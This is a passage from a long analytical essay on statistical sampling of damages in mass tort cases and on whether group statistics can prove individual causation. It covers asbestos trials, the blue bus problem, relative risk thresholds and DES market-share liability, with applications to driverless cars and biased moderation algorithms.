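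Monahan and Walker defended a judge's plan to sample from an estimated 50 million smokers of "light" cigarettes, calling it "much more likely to arrive at an accurate determination of damages" than gathering evidence case by case. Sampling would not give a more accurate total than trying every case, but courts could not hold 50 million trials.

### People far from the average

Bone replied to Saks and Blanck a year later. He accepted that averaging works for identical cases but pointed out that real cases are never identical, and that a little variation is enough to make a trial more accurate for at least some people. In his example, 1,000 cases have an average value of $500,000. 300 are worth exactly that, 450 are $50,000 above or below it, 240 are $100,000 away, and ten are $200,000 away. The standard deviation of the true values is $62,650. Bone assumed trial noise of $40,000 and a sample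 of 100.

On those figures, the average fails the condition above. Its typical error is $63,000, against $40,000 for a trial, and a trial is likely to be more accurate for 700 of the 1,000 people. Bone admitted that his choice of $40,000 was somewhat arbitrary, and it does favour trials. When he raised the noise level to about $89,000, the average was more accurate overall, with a typical error of $64,000, but a trial was still likely to be more accurate for the 250 people furthest from the middle. For the ten people at the extremes, Bone put the chance that a trial would come closer at 95 percent.

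A larger sample reduces the expected squared error of the average even for unusual cases. For someone whose loss is a distance *d* from the group average, that error is *d*² + (*t*² + *s*²)/*n*, which falls as *n* grows but never below *d*². He also argued that a larger sample makes matters worse for unusual cases, because it keeps the average closer to the middle of the group. This is true only in the sense that a small sample might by luck produce an average close to an unusual case, which a large one almost never will, but the small sample might equally miss by even more.

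A method that works very well for the group can therefore do very badly for an unusual person. Suppose a woman's true loss is $1 million in a group of 1,000 people whose losses average $100,000, and everyone else lost about $99,000. Because she is the only exception, *t* is just $28,500. With *s* = $100,000 and 50 trials, the average easily passes the test, cutting the typical error from $100,000 to about $32,000. But unless her case is in the sample, she gets roughly $900,000 less than she lost. A trial would probably have come within $200,000 of her true loss.

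Squaring the errors gives her $900,000 shortfall the same weight as 81 errors of $100,000, and the improvement for the other 999 claimants still outweighs it. The court has a one-in-20 chance of drawing her case. If it does, her verdict raises the average by about $18,000, and the defendant overpays the 950 claimants whose cases were not tried by a total of about $17 million.

Saks and Blanck saw that this risk falls on claimants. They thought a court should order sampling over claimants' objections only if it had especially good reason to believe the cases were similar enough. The claimants in *Cimino* had agreed to the plan, but Saks and Blanck quoted a colleague who doubted that a man with an unusually severe case of asbestosis would have agreed freely, or that his lawyer would even have offered him the choice.

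### Subgroups and formulas

The obvious remedy is to average over people who are more alike. Parker's five disease groups were a crude attempt at this. Saks and Blanck suggested *cluster analysis*, a statistical method for grouping similar cases. Any case that doesn't fit a group would get its own trial.

Smaller groups reduce *t*, but they also leave fewer trials for each group. Suppose a court can hold 50 trials and the true losses have a spread of $150,000. A single average would have a typical error of $152,000, compared with $100,000 for a separate trial. If the court forms ten groups with a spread of $50,000 inside each and tries five cases per group, the typical error falls to $71,000. If it forms 25 groups with a spread of $40,000 inside each and tries two cases per group, the error rises to $86,000.

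*Regression* avoids some of this trade-off. Instead of sorting people into boxes, a statistician uses the sampled verdicts to fit an equation that predicts an award from facts about the case. Bone gives an invented one:

award = $125,000 + $50,000 × health score − $750 × age

A 55-year-old with a prior health score of two would get $183,750. The equation gives different people different awards, and it can use all the trials at once.

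Saks and Blanck had some evidence from one set of asbestos cases that fewer than ten variables explained about 90 percent of the variation in what the cases were worth. This supports using regression but weakens their argument for simple averages. Noise could account for no more than the remaining 10 percent, so the heterogeneity in that set, measured as variance, would be at least nine times the noise. A single average over the whole set would therefore be far less accurate than separate trials.

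Bone's main objection to both remedies is their cost. In an asbestos case, damages depend on the person's exposure to asbestos, other carcinogens that contributed, the severity of the disease, future lost income, and mental anguish. The two sides often fight hard over these facts, and establishing them takes the kind of inquiry that a trial provides. A cheap equation has to leave some of them out, so people who differ in those respects get the same award. A court that pays to measure them properly for everyone may save little by skipping the trials.

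How damaging this is depends on which facts matter. Age and past wages are in the records, and a court could fairly easily spot a surgeon who can no longer operate. Pain is much harder to measure. Bone thought that a judge with enough information might pick out the $300,000 and $700,000 cases in his example but would struggle to tell a $400,000 case from a $450,000 one. A judge might therefore notice the woman's $1 million loss, since large differences are the easiest to see. Saks and Blanck would also have let a judge adjust awards for unusual circumstances, but someone would first have to notice those circumstances, and they may lie in facts that the court never collected.

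The court also has to find out whether it has met the condition. Trying each sampled case once reveals only the total variance, *t*² + *s*². The court could separate the two terms by trying some cases twice before different juries, since half the average squared difference between the paired verdicts estimates *s*². Saks and Blanck proposed repeated trials for this purpose. *Sampling for Individual Damages in Class Action Litigation*, written by Hillel Bavli and a co-author after the *Tyson Foods* decision, derives a threshold for when claims are similar enough that courts should admit a sample as proof of individual damages.

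A court could also hold every trial and then blend each verdict with the group average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, and Cheng claimed it as another advantage of sampling. The verdict gets a weight of *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), where *s* is the typical error in a verdict and *t* is the typical difference between a case's correct award and the group average. The group average gets the remaining weight. If the court knows the group average well, blending has a lower typical error than either method alone. With *s* = $100,000 and *t* = $50,000, the verdict gets 20 percent of the weight and the typical error is about $45,000. With *t* = $150,000, the verdict gets 69 percent and the error is about $83,000.

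Shrinkage does not reduce the number of trials, though, and Bavli and Chen note that courts generally may not replace a jury's award with a formula. Shrinkage would also undercompensate the woman with the $1 million loss. Because her group looks so uniform, the formula would treat a $1 million verdict as mostly noise and reduce her award to about $168,000.

### Errors that averaging keeps

The derivation assumed that errors are as likely to be high as low. A *bias* is an error that tends to go in one direction, and averaging does not remove a bias that all the judgments share. Saks and Blanck compared a jury to a bathroom scale that always reads 17 pounds too heavy, which gives the same wrong answer even if you step on it 50 times.

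If one generous jury hears the whole sample, its generosity also raises the awards to untried claimants. An excess of $30,000 per case, applied to 950 untried claimants, costs the defendant $28.5 million. With separate trials before many juries, generous and stingy awards would roughly cancel in the total. Saks and Blanck therefore wanted as many juries as practicable, but the calibration Cheng describes requires each jury to hear several cases. A sensible compromise, which Saks and Blanck also suggested, is to assign each of several juries a random batch of cases. Random order matters too, because a jury may judge its eightieth case differently from its first.

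Averaging the verdicts of more juries does not help if they all lean the same way. Bone expected juries in cases like *Cimino* to share some sympathies, since every case set a sick worker against a large company, and he thought making the cases more alike would probably make this worse. Outcomes across product-liability cases show how large a systematic error can be. According to Saks and Blanck, people with losses under $10,000 recovered $7.27 for each dollar they had lost, while those with losses over $1 million recovered 25 cents. These figures show, as Saks and Blanck argued, that the existing system is inaccurate, but a sample of verdicts with the same slant would pass it on to the untried cases.

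They were also too optimistic about prejudice. They cited a study of Chicago-area juries which found that black plaintiffs received smaller awards than white plaintiffs in similar situations, and suggested that averaging could remove such effects. Suppose half the plaintiffs in a group are black and juries award each of them $20,000 too little. Averaging closes the gap between black and white plaintiffs by paying everyone $10,000 too little, so the total underpayment stays the same and becomes harder to see.

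Saks and Blanck could take this relaxed view partly because they defined the true award as whatever juries would award on average, which means that juries as a whole cannot be wrong. They observed that the law makes much the same assumption about pain and suffering, where no outside standard exists. But a verdict on medical bills or lost wages can be checked against an outside standard, and so can many automated decisions, such as whether a person met the conditions for a benefit.

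The same arithmetic applies to human or software reviewers who check claims or decisions. Suppose 50 reviewers each estimate the same loss with a typical error of $100,000. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about $14,000. If half of the error variance comes from something they share, such as a misleading manual, their average will typically be off by about $71,000, and adding another thousand reviewers would barely reduce that error.

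People who work in one office share a manual, training and perhaps prejudices, but they also differ in ways that partly cancel out when their verdicts are averaged. Fifty copies of one program may share nearly everything. A program that always returns the same answer for the same file has no noise, but it can still be wrong about every file of a certain kind. If a program's answers vary from run to run, averaging several runs will reduce the variation but leave any bias the program learned from its training data.

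In 1992, Saks and Blanck considered fitting a mathematical model to jury decisions and using it to set the remaining awards. They cited research finding that simple models of this kind often make more consistent and accurate decisions than the people they imitate. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and it applies the same standard to the eightieth case as to the first. But it also repeats any bias in the decisions it learned from.

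Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that they are right, unless they tend to make different errors. Bavli and Chen give an example in which blending a verdict with comparison cases makes it less accurate. The correct award is $2 million, and single verdicts have a standard deviation of $2 million. The comparison cases average $4.2 million, with a standard deviation of only $200,000, so the formula gives them nearly all the weight and the expected squared error rises by about 19 percent. If the comparison cases have the same average but a standard deviation of $1.5 million, the formula gives them less weight and the error falls by 37 percent. Finding a shared bias requires comparing the judgments with evidence from another source, such as medical records, payslips or a reviewer who learned the job from different cases.

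## Can a statistic about a group settle what happened to one person?

An average award can come close to what a person lost without showing that the defendant caused the loss. This was a main reason judges rejected the Texas asbestos plans, which left out *specific causation*, or proof that a product caused this person's injury and not just that it can cause such injuries. But a plaintiff in an ordinary civil case only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If a company caused most of the injuries in a group, it more likely than not caused any one of them picked at random, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why that should not be enough.

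### The blue bus and the gatecrasher

One night in February 1941, an oncoming bus travelling at about 40 miles an hour forced a woman driving on Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the sole franchise to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable put a bus on the route at about that time. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this was not enough evidence to put before a jury, because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. The mathematical chances perhaps favoured the woman's claim, but the court required evidence that could produce an actual belief in it.

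*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives an example that philosophers now discuss. A bus injures someone. In one scenario, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. A court that blamed Blue Bus in 100 such cases would be wrong about 30 times with either kind of evidence. Yet courts accept the witness's testimony and usually refuse to rely on the market share.

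A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. John was there, and nobody knows whether he paid. There is a 99 percent chance that he is a gatecrasher, which is far more certainty than most eyewitnesses could offer, but it seems wrong to hold him liable on that figure alone. The organiser could use the same figure to win against all 1,000 people, including the ten who paid.

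### Evidence with a causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a weaving taxi that causes a crash on a night when the Red Cab Company is running six of every ten cabs in town. She thought the company's market share lacks a causal connection to the accident, since neither explains the other. Other evidence could have such a connection. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the crash. If a red cab with a drunken driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both accidents.

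Thomson accepted some statistics as evidence about an individual. A man who believes an employer rejected him because of his race may show that the racial makeup of its workforce is very different from that of the local population. Thomson counted this disparity as evidence about his case because an intention to discriminate would explain both the disparity and his rejection.

Thomson used a lottery to explain why a causal link should matter. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. He can be 95 percent confident that Bert will lose, but he does not *know* it, and he would be wrong to tell Bert that he knows it and that Bert may as well throw the tickets away. Bert could fairly complain about this advice even if he lost. A jury that gives a verdict also invites people to act on it, and they will. If the jury has only the six-in-ten figure, its verdict is true only by luck. Thomson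 thought that, for a verdict to be fair, the jury needs something that would guarantee its truth, as a causal link does, although a civil jury need only think it more likely than not that it has such a guarantee.

This describes the discomfort well, but it doesn't show that courts should act on it. Thomson accepted that an eyewitness can be less reliable than a statistic, so insisting on a causal link may mean more wrong verdicts. Enoch and colleagues press this objection by imagining a parent choosing which criminal courts her children will live under. She can have courts that convict only when they know the accused is guilty, or courts that rely on less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a fetish for knowledge. They also reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's argument.

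### Evidence that would have been different

Their own account starts from *sensitivity*. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. A finding based only on market share is not sensitive, because the share would have been 70 percent whichever bus was involved. They think DNA evidence passes the test, even though it also comes with statistics, because an innocent man's DNA would very probably not have matched.

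Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on behaviour, not for its own sake. They adapted this idea from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98 percent of the people inside have not paid. If courts convict on that figure, he will be convicted whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If they rely on a camera at the fence instead, he has a reason to pay, because the evidence will depend on what he does.

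The main weakness of this argument is that it depends on the case, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. It fits John perfectly but the bus company less well. Suppose Blue Bus causes 70 of every 100 accidents in which nobody can identify the bus, and its rivals cause the other 30. A court that relies on market share will make Blue Bus pay for all 100. The company still saves money with each accident it prevents, so it has a reason to be careful. Its rivals pay nothing however badly they drive, so liability gives them no reason to be careful. Blue Bus has a different complaint, that it pays for 30 accidents it had no power to prevent. Enoch and colleagues also admit that their argument seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts accept without much worry.

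The legal scholar Michael Pardo has argued that courts should look for *safety* instead, which roughly means that a finding could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) replied in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that they doubt safety's value here and remain sceptical about letting theories of knowledge shape legal policy. Sensitivity is still a useful test for someone who accepts neither theory. If a piece of evidence would have been exactly the same had the defendant done nothing wrong, a court can't learn much from it about what this defendant did.

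### When the risk doubles

Courts are more willing to reason from a group to a person when the suspected cause is a drug or a toxic substance, because better evidence often does not exist. Höfler (2005) explains in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that a single case usually offers no objective way to tell whether a treatment caused an outcome. His exception is a bullet that investigators can match to a gun, but most diseases leave no comparable evidence of their cause.

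Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, can compare groups instead. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 10 in 100,000 unexposed people fall ill and 30 in 100,000 exposed people do, the RR is 3. About ten of the 30 exposed patients would presumably have fallen ill anyway, and the exposure accounts for the other 20. For a patient picked at random from the 30, the chance that the exposure was the cause is 20/30, or 67 percent. In general,

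probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

This passes 50 percent when the RR is above 2. An American court used that threshold in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccinations. The judge, quoted on the defence lawyer's blog Schachtman Law (2011), held that an RR above two met the plaintiff's burden of proof. He applied the threshold to patients whose illness had begun about as long after vaccination as the plaintiff's, which made the group more like the individual.

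Not every court agrees. The blog also lists a federal appeals court that rejected a trial judge's use of a "doubling dose" in the Three Mile Island litigation. In Britain, the Supreme Court discussed the test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* but did not need to decide on it, according to Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021). The justices expressed different views, and lawyers still refer to the test.

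The formula is only as good as the comparison behind it. If the exposed people also smoke more, smoking may account for some of the 20 extra cases. Even a perfect study gives the probability for a patient drawn at random, and a real plaintiff may be unusual. Imagine that nine in ten people are immune to the effects of the exposure, while the rest become 21 times as likely to fall ill:

| Group | People | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | True probability of causation |
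|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune to the exposure | 90,000 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| Susceptible | 10,000 | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 67% |

A court that applies 67 percent to all 30 patients will compensate nine people whose illness had nothing to do with the exposure. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If susceptible people were only six times as likely to fall ill, the overall RR would be 1.5 and every patient would lose, even though the probability that the exposure caused a susceptible patient's illness would be 83 percent. Schachtman Law replies to such objections that researchers can study the relevant subgroup and calculate its own relative risk, but they can do this only if somebody knows what makes people susceptible.

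The formula can also miss harm when an exposure brings an illness forward. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. The exposure shortened the first person's life, but by the end of the study one exposed person and one unexposed person have died, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero.

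For this reason, an RR above 2 is more informative than one below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, describes the formula as a lower bound on the probability of causation, as long as nothing makes the plaintiff atypical. An RR above 2 can then show that causation is more likely than not, but an RR below 2 does not show that it is unlikely, and other evidence may still establish that it is more likely than not.

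Compensation schemes have tailored the calculation more closely to the individual. South Korea has used it in cases of radiation-related cancer since 2005, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018). *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes how investigators assessed a radiation oncologist with leukaemia. They worked out his dose from his patient numbers, the length of the treatments and measurements of radiation in the workplace, then used a version of the same formula with a 50 percent threshold. Like the calculation of the time workers spent changing in *Tyson Foods*, the assessment combined individual records with a general figure for what nobody could observe.

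With any threshold, a small difference in relative risk can still decide whether a manufacturer pays every patient or none. At a relative risk of 1.9, the probability of causation is 47 percent, and the manufacturer pays none of 100 patients even though its product probably made about 47 of them ill. At 2.1, the probability is 52 percent, and the manufacturer pays all 100.

### Paying by market share

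The Supreme Court of California avoided an all-or-nothing result in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages, and it could cause cancer in the patients' daughters at least ten or twelve years later. Judith Sindell, who had needed surgery for a malignant tumour, knew that her mother had taken DES but not which company had made it. About 200 companies had sold the drug, all using the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock.

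California already had a rule for cases in which a victim could not tell which defendant had caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a man, and one of them hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot that hit the man. That rule would not work for Sindell, because only five companies were before the court on appeal and perhaps none of them had made her mother's pills. The judges therefore adopted a new rule for plaintiffs who sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that their mothers might have taken. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills. One company had already escaped liability because it had not made DES until after Sindell was born.

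If 1,000 women each lost $100,000, a company with 20 percent of the market would pay each woman $20,000 under market-share liability, or $20 million in total. Its own pills probably injured about 200 of the women, whose losses also come to $20 million. Under the ordinary rule, that company would pay nothing, because the chance that it injured any particular woman is only 20 percent, while a company with 60 percent of the market would pay all 1,000 women in full. Market-share liability gets each company's total about right without matching companies to victims. This works for DES because the pills were identical. If one company's pills had been twice as dangerous as the others, its share of sales would have understated its share of the harm.

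Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a woman whom it had very probably never harmed. The plaintiffs' lawyers had described the issue as "a mere matching of plaintiffs and defendants", and he answered that tort law had insisted on that match for over 100 years. He also complained that nobody could tell how large a "substantial" share was, and the Supreme Court of California later had to consider whether 10 percent of national sales was enough.

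Richardson was right about how much the rule gives up. Market shares fail both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test, since they would have been the same whoever made the pills. But the majority had reasons that do not apply to the blue bus. Blue Bus did nothing wrong if another company's bus caused the accident, whereas the DES makers, on Sindell's account, had all sold a dangerous drug without adequate tests or warnings. The majority thought that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, particularly when the drug's long-delayed effects had helped make proof impossible. The rule also replaced only proof of who made the pills, and did not assume that any woman was ill.

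### A low crash rate as a defence

AI developers usually want to reason from the group to the individual in the other direction. Their systems rarely fail, so they may argue that a system was probably not to blame in a particular case. This can go badly wrong even when the safety record is accurate and excellent. Here are invented figures for human drivers and a driverless fleet, per million miles:

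| | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 2 |
| Own fault | 5 | 1.8 |
| Someone else's fault | 5 | 0.2 |
| Share that are own fault | 50% | 90% |

The fleet is far safer than human drivers, with 80 percent fewer crashes overall and 64 percent fewer that it causes. But it is at fault in 90 percent of its crashes, compared with 50 percent for the humans, because crashes caused by other people fell even more sharply, from 5 to 0.2.

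A crash rate gives the chance that a car will crash in the next million miles. Once a crash has happened, the relevant probability is

share at fault = at-fault crashes / all crashes

The fleet has two crashes per million miles and causes 1.8 of them, or 90 percent. Halving both numbers would halve the crash rate but leave that share unchanged. Another fleet might also have two crashes per million miles but cause only 0.2 of them, or 10 percent. We therefore can't tell from the crash rate alone who caused a given crash. The first fleet's low rate of at-fault crashes, 1.8 compared with 5, doesn't help either, because nearly all the miles behind that figure passed without a crash.

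But an injured cyclist should not win simply by citing the 90 percent. That would raise the same problem as the blue bus case, because the fleet's owner would pay for the one crash in ten that somebody else caused. The owner's low crash rate and the cyclist's 90 percent would be virtually the same whoever ran the red light, but a recording of the junction would differ. Sindell had no such evidence, and a court has much less excuse for relying on shares when it exists.

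### Harms that only a group can prove

Sometimes the statistics leave almost no doubt that a system has harmed people but don't show which people. Take a moderation algorithm that removes 2 percent of most creators' posts and 3 percent of comparable posts by creators who write in a minority dialect. If those creators publish 100,000 posts, they lose 3,000 instead of the roughly 2,000 they would have lost under equal treatment. Chance would typically change that 2,000 by only about 44, so it can't explain the extra 1,000. But the relative risk is 1.5, which means the probability that the bias caused any one removal is only a third, so a creator who sues alone will lose unless she has other evidence.

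On Thomson's account, the disparity is the right kind of evidence, because a bias in the algorithm would explain both the overall pattern and the removal of a particular post. But the disparity doesn't make it probable enough that bias caused that removal. Blue Bus's market share had the opposite problem, since it made the company's responsibility probable enough but had no causal link to the accident.

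Unlike Sindell, who could not identify the company that harmed her, the creators know which company is responsible but not which of them it harmed. A court could adapt the market-share idea by awarding every creator a third of the loss for each removed post. The company would pay roughly the right total, but two thirds of the money would go to people whose posts would have come down anyway, and the victims would receive a third of what they lost. Repairing the algorithm, however, does not require anyone to identify the victims.

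With software, it may be possible to get evidence about the individual case. Nobody can rerun a patient's life without the vaccine, but the company could put a removed post back through the same version of the algorithm with the dialect changed and see whether it stays up. This would require that the company kept the old version and the original inputs, that somebody can make it run the test, and that the dialect can be changed without changing what the post means.

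For some claims, even a perfect rerun would not help. If a developer trains a language model on a million books, removing any one of them would barely change the model or its revenue, while removing all of them might ruin the model. An author who sues alone for the profits from her book would have to admit that they are close to zero, and better evidence about her book would only confirm this, even though the million authors together may have supplied much of what the developer sells.

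## What is a person owed beyond an accurate result?

Suppose a court avoids all of these problems. It finds that a company made a group of people ill, works out the average loss correctly, and sends a woman with lung disease a cheque that happens to match what she lost. She has never spoken to a judge, and nobody has told her what the company did. Whether she still has a complaint depends on what courts are for. Bone distinguished an *outcome-oriented* view, on which a court's work is valuable only for its results, from a *process-oriented* view, on which taking part has value in itself. On the first view, the court owes her nothing more once the cheque is right.

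### A day in court

American lawyers call the process-oriented ideal a "day in court". Rosenberg (1987), in *Class Actions for Mass Torts*, described it as a promise that the court will decide each case on its own facts and give the parties a good deal of control over the proceedings. He was attacking the ideal, but there is a strong case for it. A court that settles someone's rights without listening to her fails to respect her as an individual. A hearing also helps people make their case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a welfare agency could stop someone's payments. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, and in person they could adapt their argument to whatever the official seemed to think important. The woman with a $1 million loss in a group averaging $100,000 needs the same chance to show how her case differs from the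 others.

When a court tries only a sample of cases, most claimants lose the chance to be heard on their own losses. In *Cimino*, only about 7 percent of the plaintiffs had their losses tried in the random sample. The company took part in all of those trials, so the workers lost far more of their say than it did, yet the company appealed.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view of hearings in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided that Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won, but the process took more than a year. He argued that the hearing should come first. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. It decided that he had no right to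 a full hearing before his benefits stopped.

The Court gave no formula, but its reasoning resembles a comparison of averages. Suppose, with invented figures, that an earlier hearing would cut the chance of wrongly stopping someone's benefits from 3 percent to 1 percent, and that a wrong decision costs the average person $5,000. The hearing is then worth 0.02 × $5,000, or $100 per person, so it fails the test if it costs $400. It would be worth $1,000 for a man who would lose a $50,000 house, but the test uses the average loss. The Court wrote that the risk of error that counts is the risk in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

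The majority thought a disabled worker would probably need the money less than someone on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on being poor and other help was available. Eldridge may have been an exception. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed to indications that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

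The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent, which covered only people who had failed once and appealed again. Among everyone whose benefits the agency had denied, the rate was 12.2 percent. Excluding the mistakes that the agency corrected fairly quickly when asked to reconsider lowered it to 3.3 percent. None of these figures includes wrongful denials that were never appealed. The Court gave the statistics little weight, saying they "rarely provide a satisfactory measure of the fairness" of a process.

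*Mathews* only allowed the government to postpone a hearing, so it supports relying on averages less than it appears to. The Court repeated that a person must get some kind of hearing before permanently losing property. The judges who approved the Marcos sample used the same balancing test, but most claimants in that case would never have a hearing of their own.

### Do people want to be heard?

Burch's *Procedural Justice in Nonclass Aggregation* reviews research on how people react to legal procedures. One study it covers, *The Perception of Justice* (1989) by E. Allan Lind and colleagues, examined what people in injury lawsuits thought of trials, court-run arbitration and settlement conferences with a judge. Winners were more satisfied than losers, but satisfaction had less to do with the result, the cost or the delay than with how the experience compared with people's expectations.

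This shows that litigants care about more than money, but it doesn't show that they need a hearing. If satisfaction depends on expectations, people who never expected a hearing may not miss one, and a court could raise satisfaction just by promising less. The procedures in the study also did not include an averaged award.

The fund that compensated victims of the September 11 attacks offers more direct evidence, though only from one person. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran it, feared that hearings for grieving families would bring delay and controversy. He offered every eligible claimant a hearing anyway, and later called the hearings the essential reason for the fund's success. He was judging his own programme, and there was no similar fund without hearings to compare it with. But the fund shows that an institution can listen to people without giving each of them a trial.

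### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg thought the day-in-court ideal ignored the people who never get to court. Proving that a chemical causes cancer can cost more than one victim's claim is worth. A company facing thousands of similar claims can prepare its defence once and spread the cost, while each victim's lawyer has to start again. Many victims therefore recover nothing, and the rest lose much of their award to expenses. He had no doubt that people shut out by the cost of a trial would prefer an average payment to "no justice at all".

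He also argued that people with above-average losses could gain from averaging. Suppose the average loss is $50,000, a separate trial costs a plaintiff $40,000, and each person's share of the cost of a sampled case is $2,000. Assume that every claim succeeds. A woman who lost $80,000 keeps $40,000 after a trial but $48,000 under averaging. A trial leaves her better off only if

her loss > average loss + trial cost − her share of the sampling cost

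which is $88,000 here. Someone who lost $30,000 could not afford to sue alone at all. But the woman who lost $1 million would keep $960,000 after a trial and $48,000 under averaging. Rosenberg wanted to make class treatment compulsory, although he accepted that a court might sometimes allow separate trials on damages within it.

A day in court is also rare in practice. Rosenberg noted that more than 90 percent of injury claims settle. Burch describes a settlement over the painkiller Vioxx whose original terms required each participating lawyer to recommend the deal to every eligible client and to stop representing anyone who refused. Those clients had little control over their cases, even though they had individual claims and their own lawyers.

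Rosenberg went much further in *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* (2014), where he dismissed the day-in-court ideal as nonsense and argued that lawsuits should mainly deter companies from taking unreasonable risks. In his example, a firm's car causes $100 of harm and its truck causes $300. A court picks one claim at random and doubles it, so the firm pays either $200 or $600, an average of $400. If the firm could have avoided a further $400 of expected harm by spending $150 on safety, it has the same reason to spend the money as it would if both claims went to trial. The court can sample claims that have nothing in common except the defendant.

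Under this plan, the damages would generally go to a national insurance programme, such as Social Security, rather than directly to the people whose injuries gave rise to the claims. That makes sense if deterrence is all that matters, but it abandons the best part of his earlier argument, that averaging would get money to victims who would otherwise receive none. The earlier argument is convincing for small claims that nobody could afford to bring alone. But it shows only that a full trial for everyone costs too much, and Feinberg's hearings were a cheaper way to listen to people.

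### Who owes whom

*Corrective justice* is the idea that someone who wrongfully harms another person must repair the harm. Abramowicz notes that its supporters agree that innocent victims should get compensation but disagree about whether the wrongdoer has to pay it. If a public fund covers a victim's whole loss, some would say justice has been done and others would say the wrongdoer still has a debt. Rosenberg's later plan satisfies neither group, because the wrongdoer pays but the victim may receive nothing for this wrong.

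An averaged award can make the right company pay the right people, but in the wrong amounts. Victims who were badly hurt get too little and those who were lightly hurt get too much, which looks like a transfer from one victim to another.

Bone considered arguments from rights as well as efficiency, and concluded that sampling could be justified in some situations despite a significant loss of accuracy. He started by asking what a court should do when it lacks the resources to try every case. A supporter of corrective justice has a good reason to accept sampling in those conditions. If the company's duty is to repair the harm as well as the courts can manage, a rough award now may fulfil it better than an exact one that a worker with mesothelioma does not live to collect. But scarcity excuses only the errors it makes unavoidable, so a court that could see from a woman's wage records that she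 had lost ten times the average would have no excuse for ignoring them. In *A Normative Evaluation of Actuarial Litigation* (2011), Bone argued that courts could justify sampling in many more situations than they recognise and that their reluctance does society considerable harm.

Compensating a victim in full does not settle whether anyone did wrong. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chamber gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as they pay for any injury. Full compensation would not make this acceptable. A victim may therefore want a court to say that the company wronged her, even if a fund has already covered her bills.

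The law professor Alexandra Lahav defends sampling because she values equality among litigants. In *An Essay in Honor of Robert Bone*, Lahav (2023) says that Bone's criticism of the day-in-court ideal greatly influenced her work. In the summary of an earlier article, which Blackman (2011) reprinted in *This Article defends district court attempts to achieve equality among litigants*, she complained that the right to a day in court had overshadowed the right to equal treatment. If two workers have the same disease and the same losses, but one jury awards $200,000 and another awards $2 million, the courts have treated them unequally, however carefully each jury listened. Awarding both workers the average would remove the difference.

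This is a strong argument when the difference comes from the juries. But equality also requires courts to treat different cases differently, and giving $100,000 to both a woman who lost $1 million and a man who lost $99,000 does not treat them equally. So the argument from equality, like the argument from accuracy, works best when the real differences between cases are small compared with the noise. It also counts against letting the sampled workers in *Cimino* keep their own verdicts, because some workers' awards would still have depended on which jury they got.

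### Justifying a risk to each person

Rosenberg had another reason for thinking that averages could be fair to individuals. Before an accident, everyone exposed to the danger may face much the same risk, so a rule that treats them alike seems to respect each of them. After the accident, one of them is hurt and the others are not. Moral philosophers similarly disagree about which of these points of view matters.

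This question arises within *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if it follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so different people's harms can't be added together. A contractualist therefore saves one person from death even if this leaves a huge number of others with headaches.

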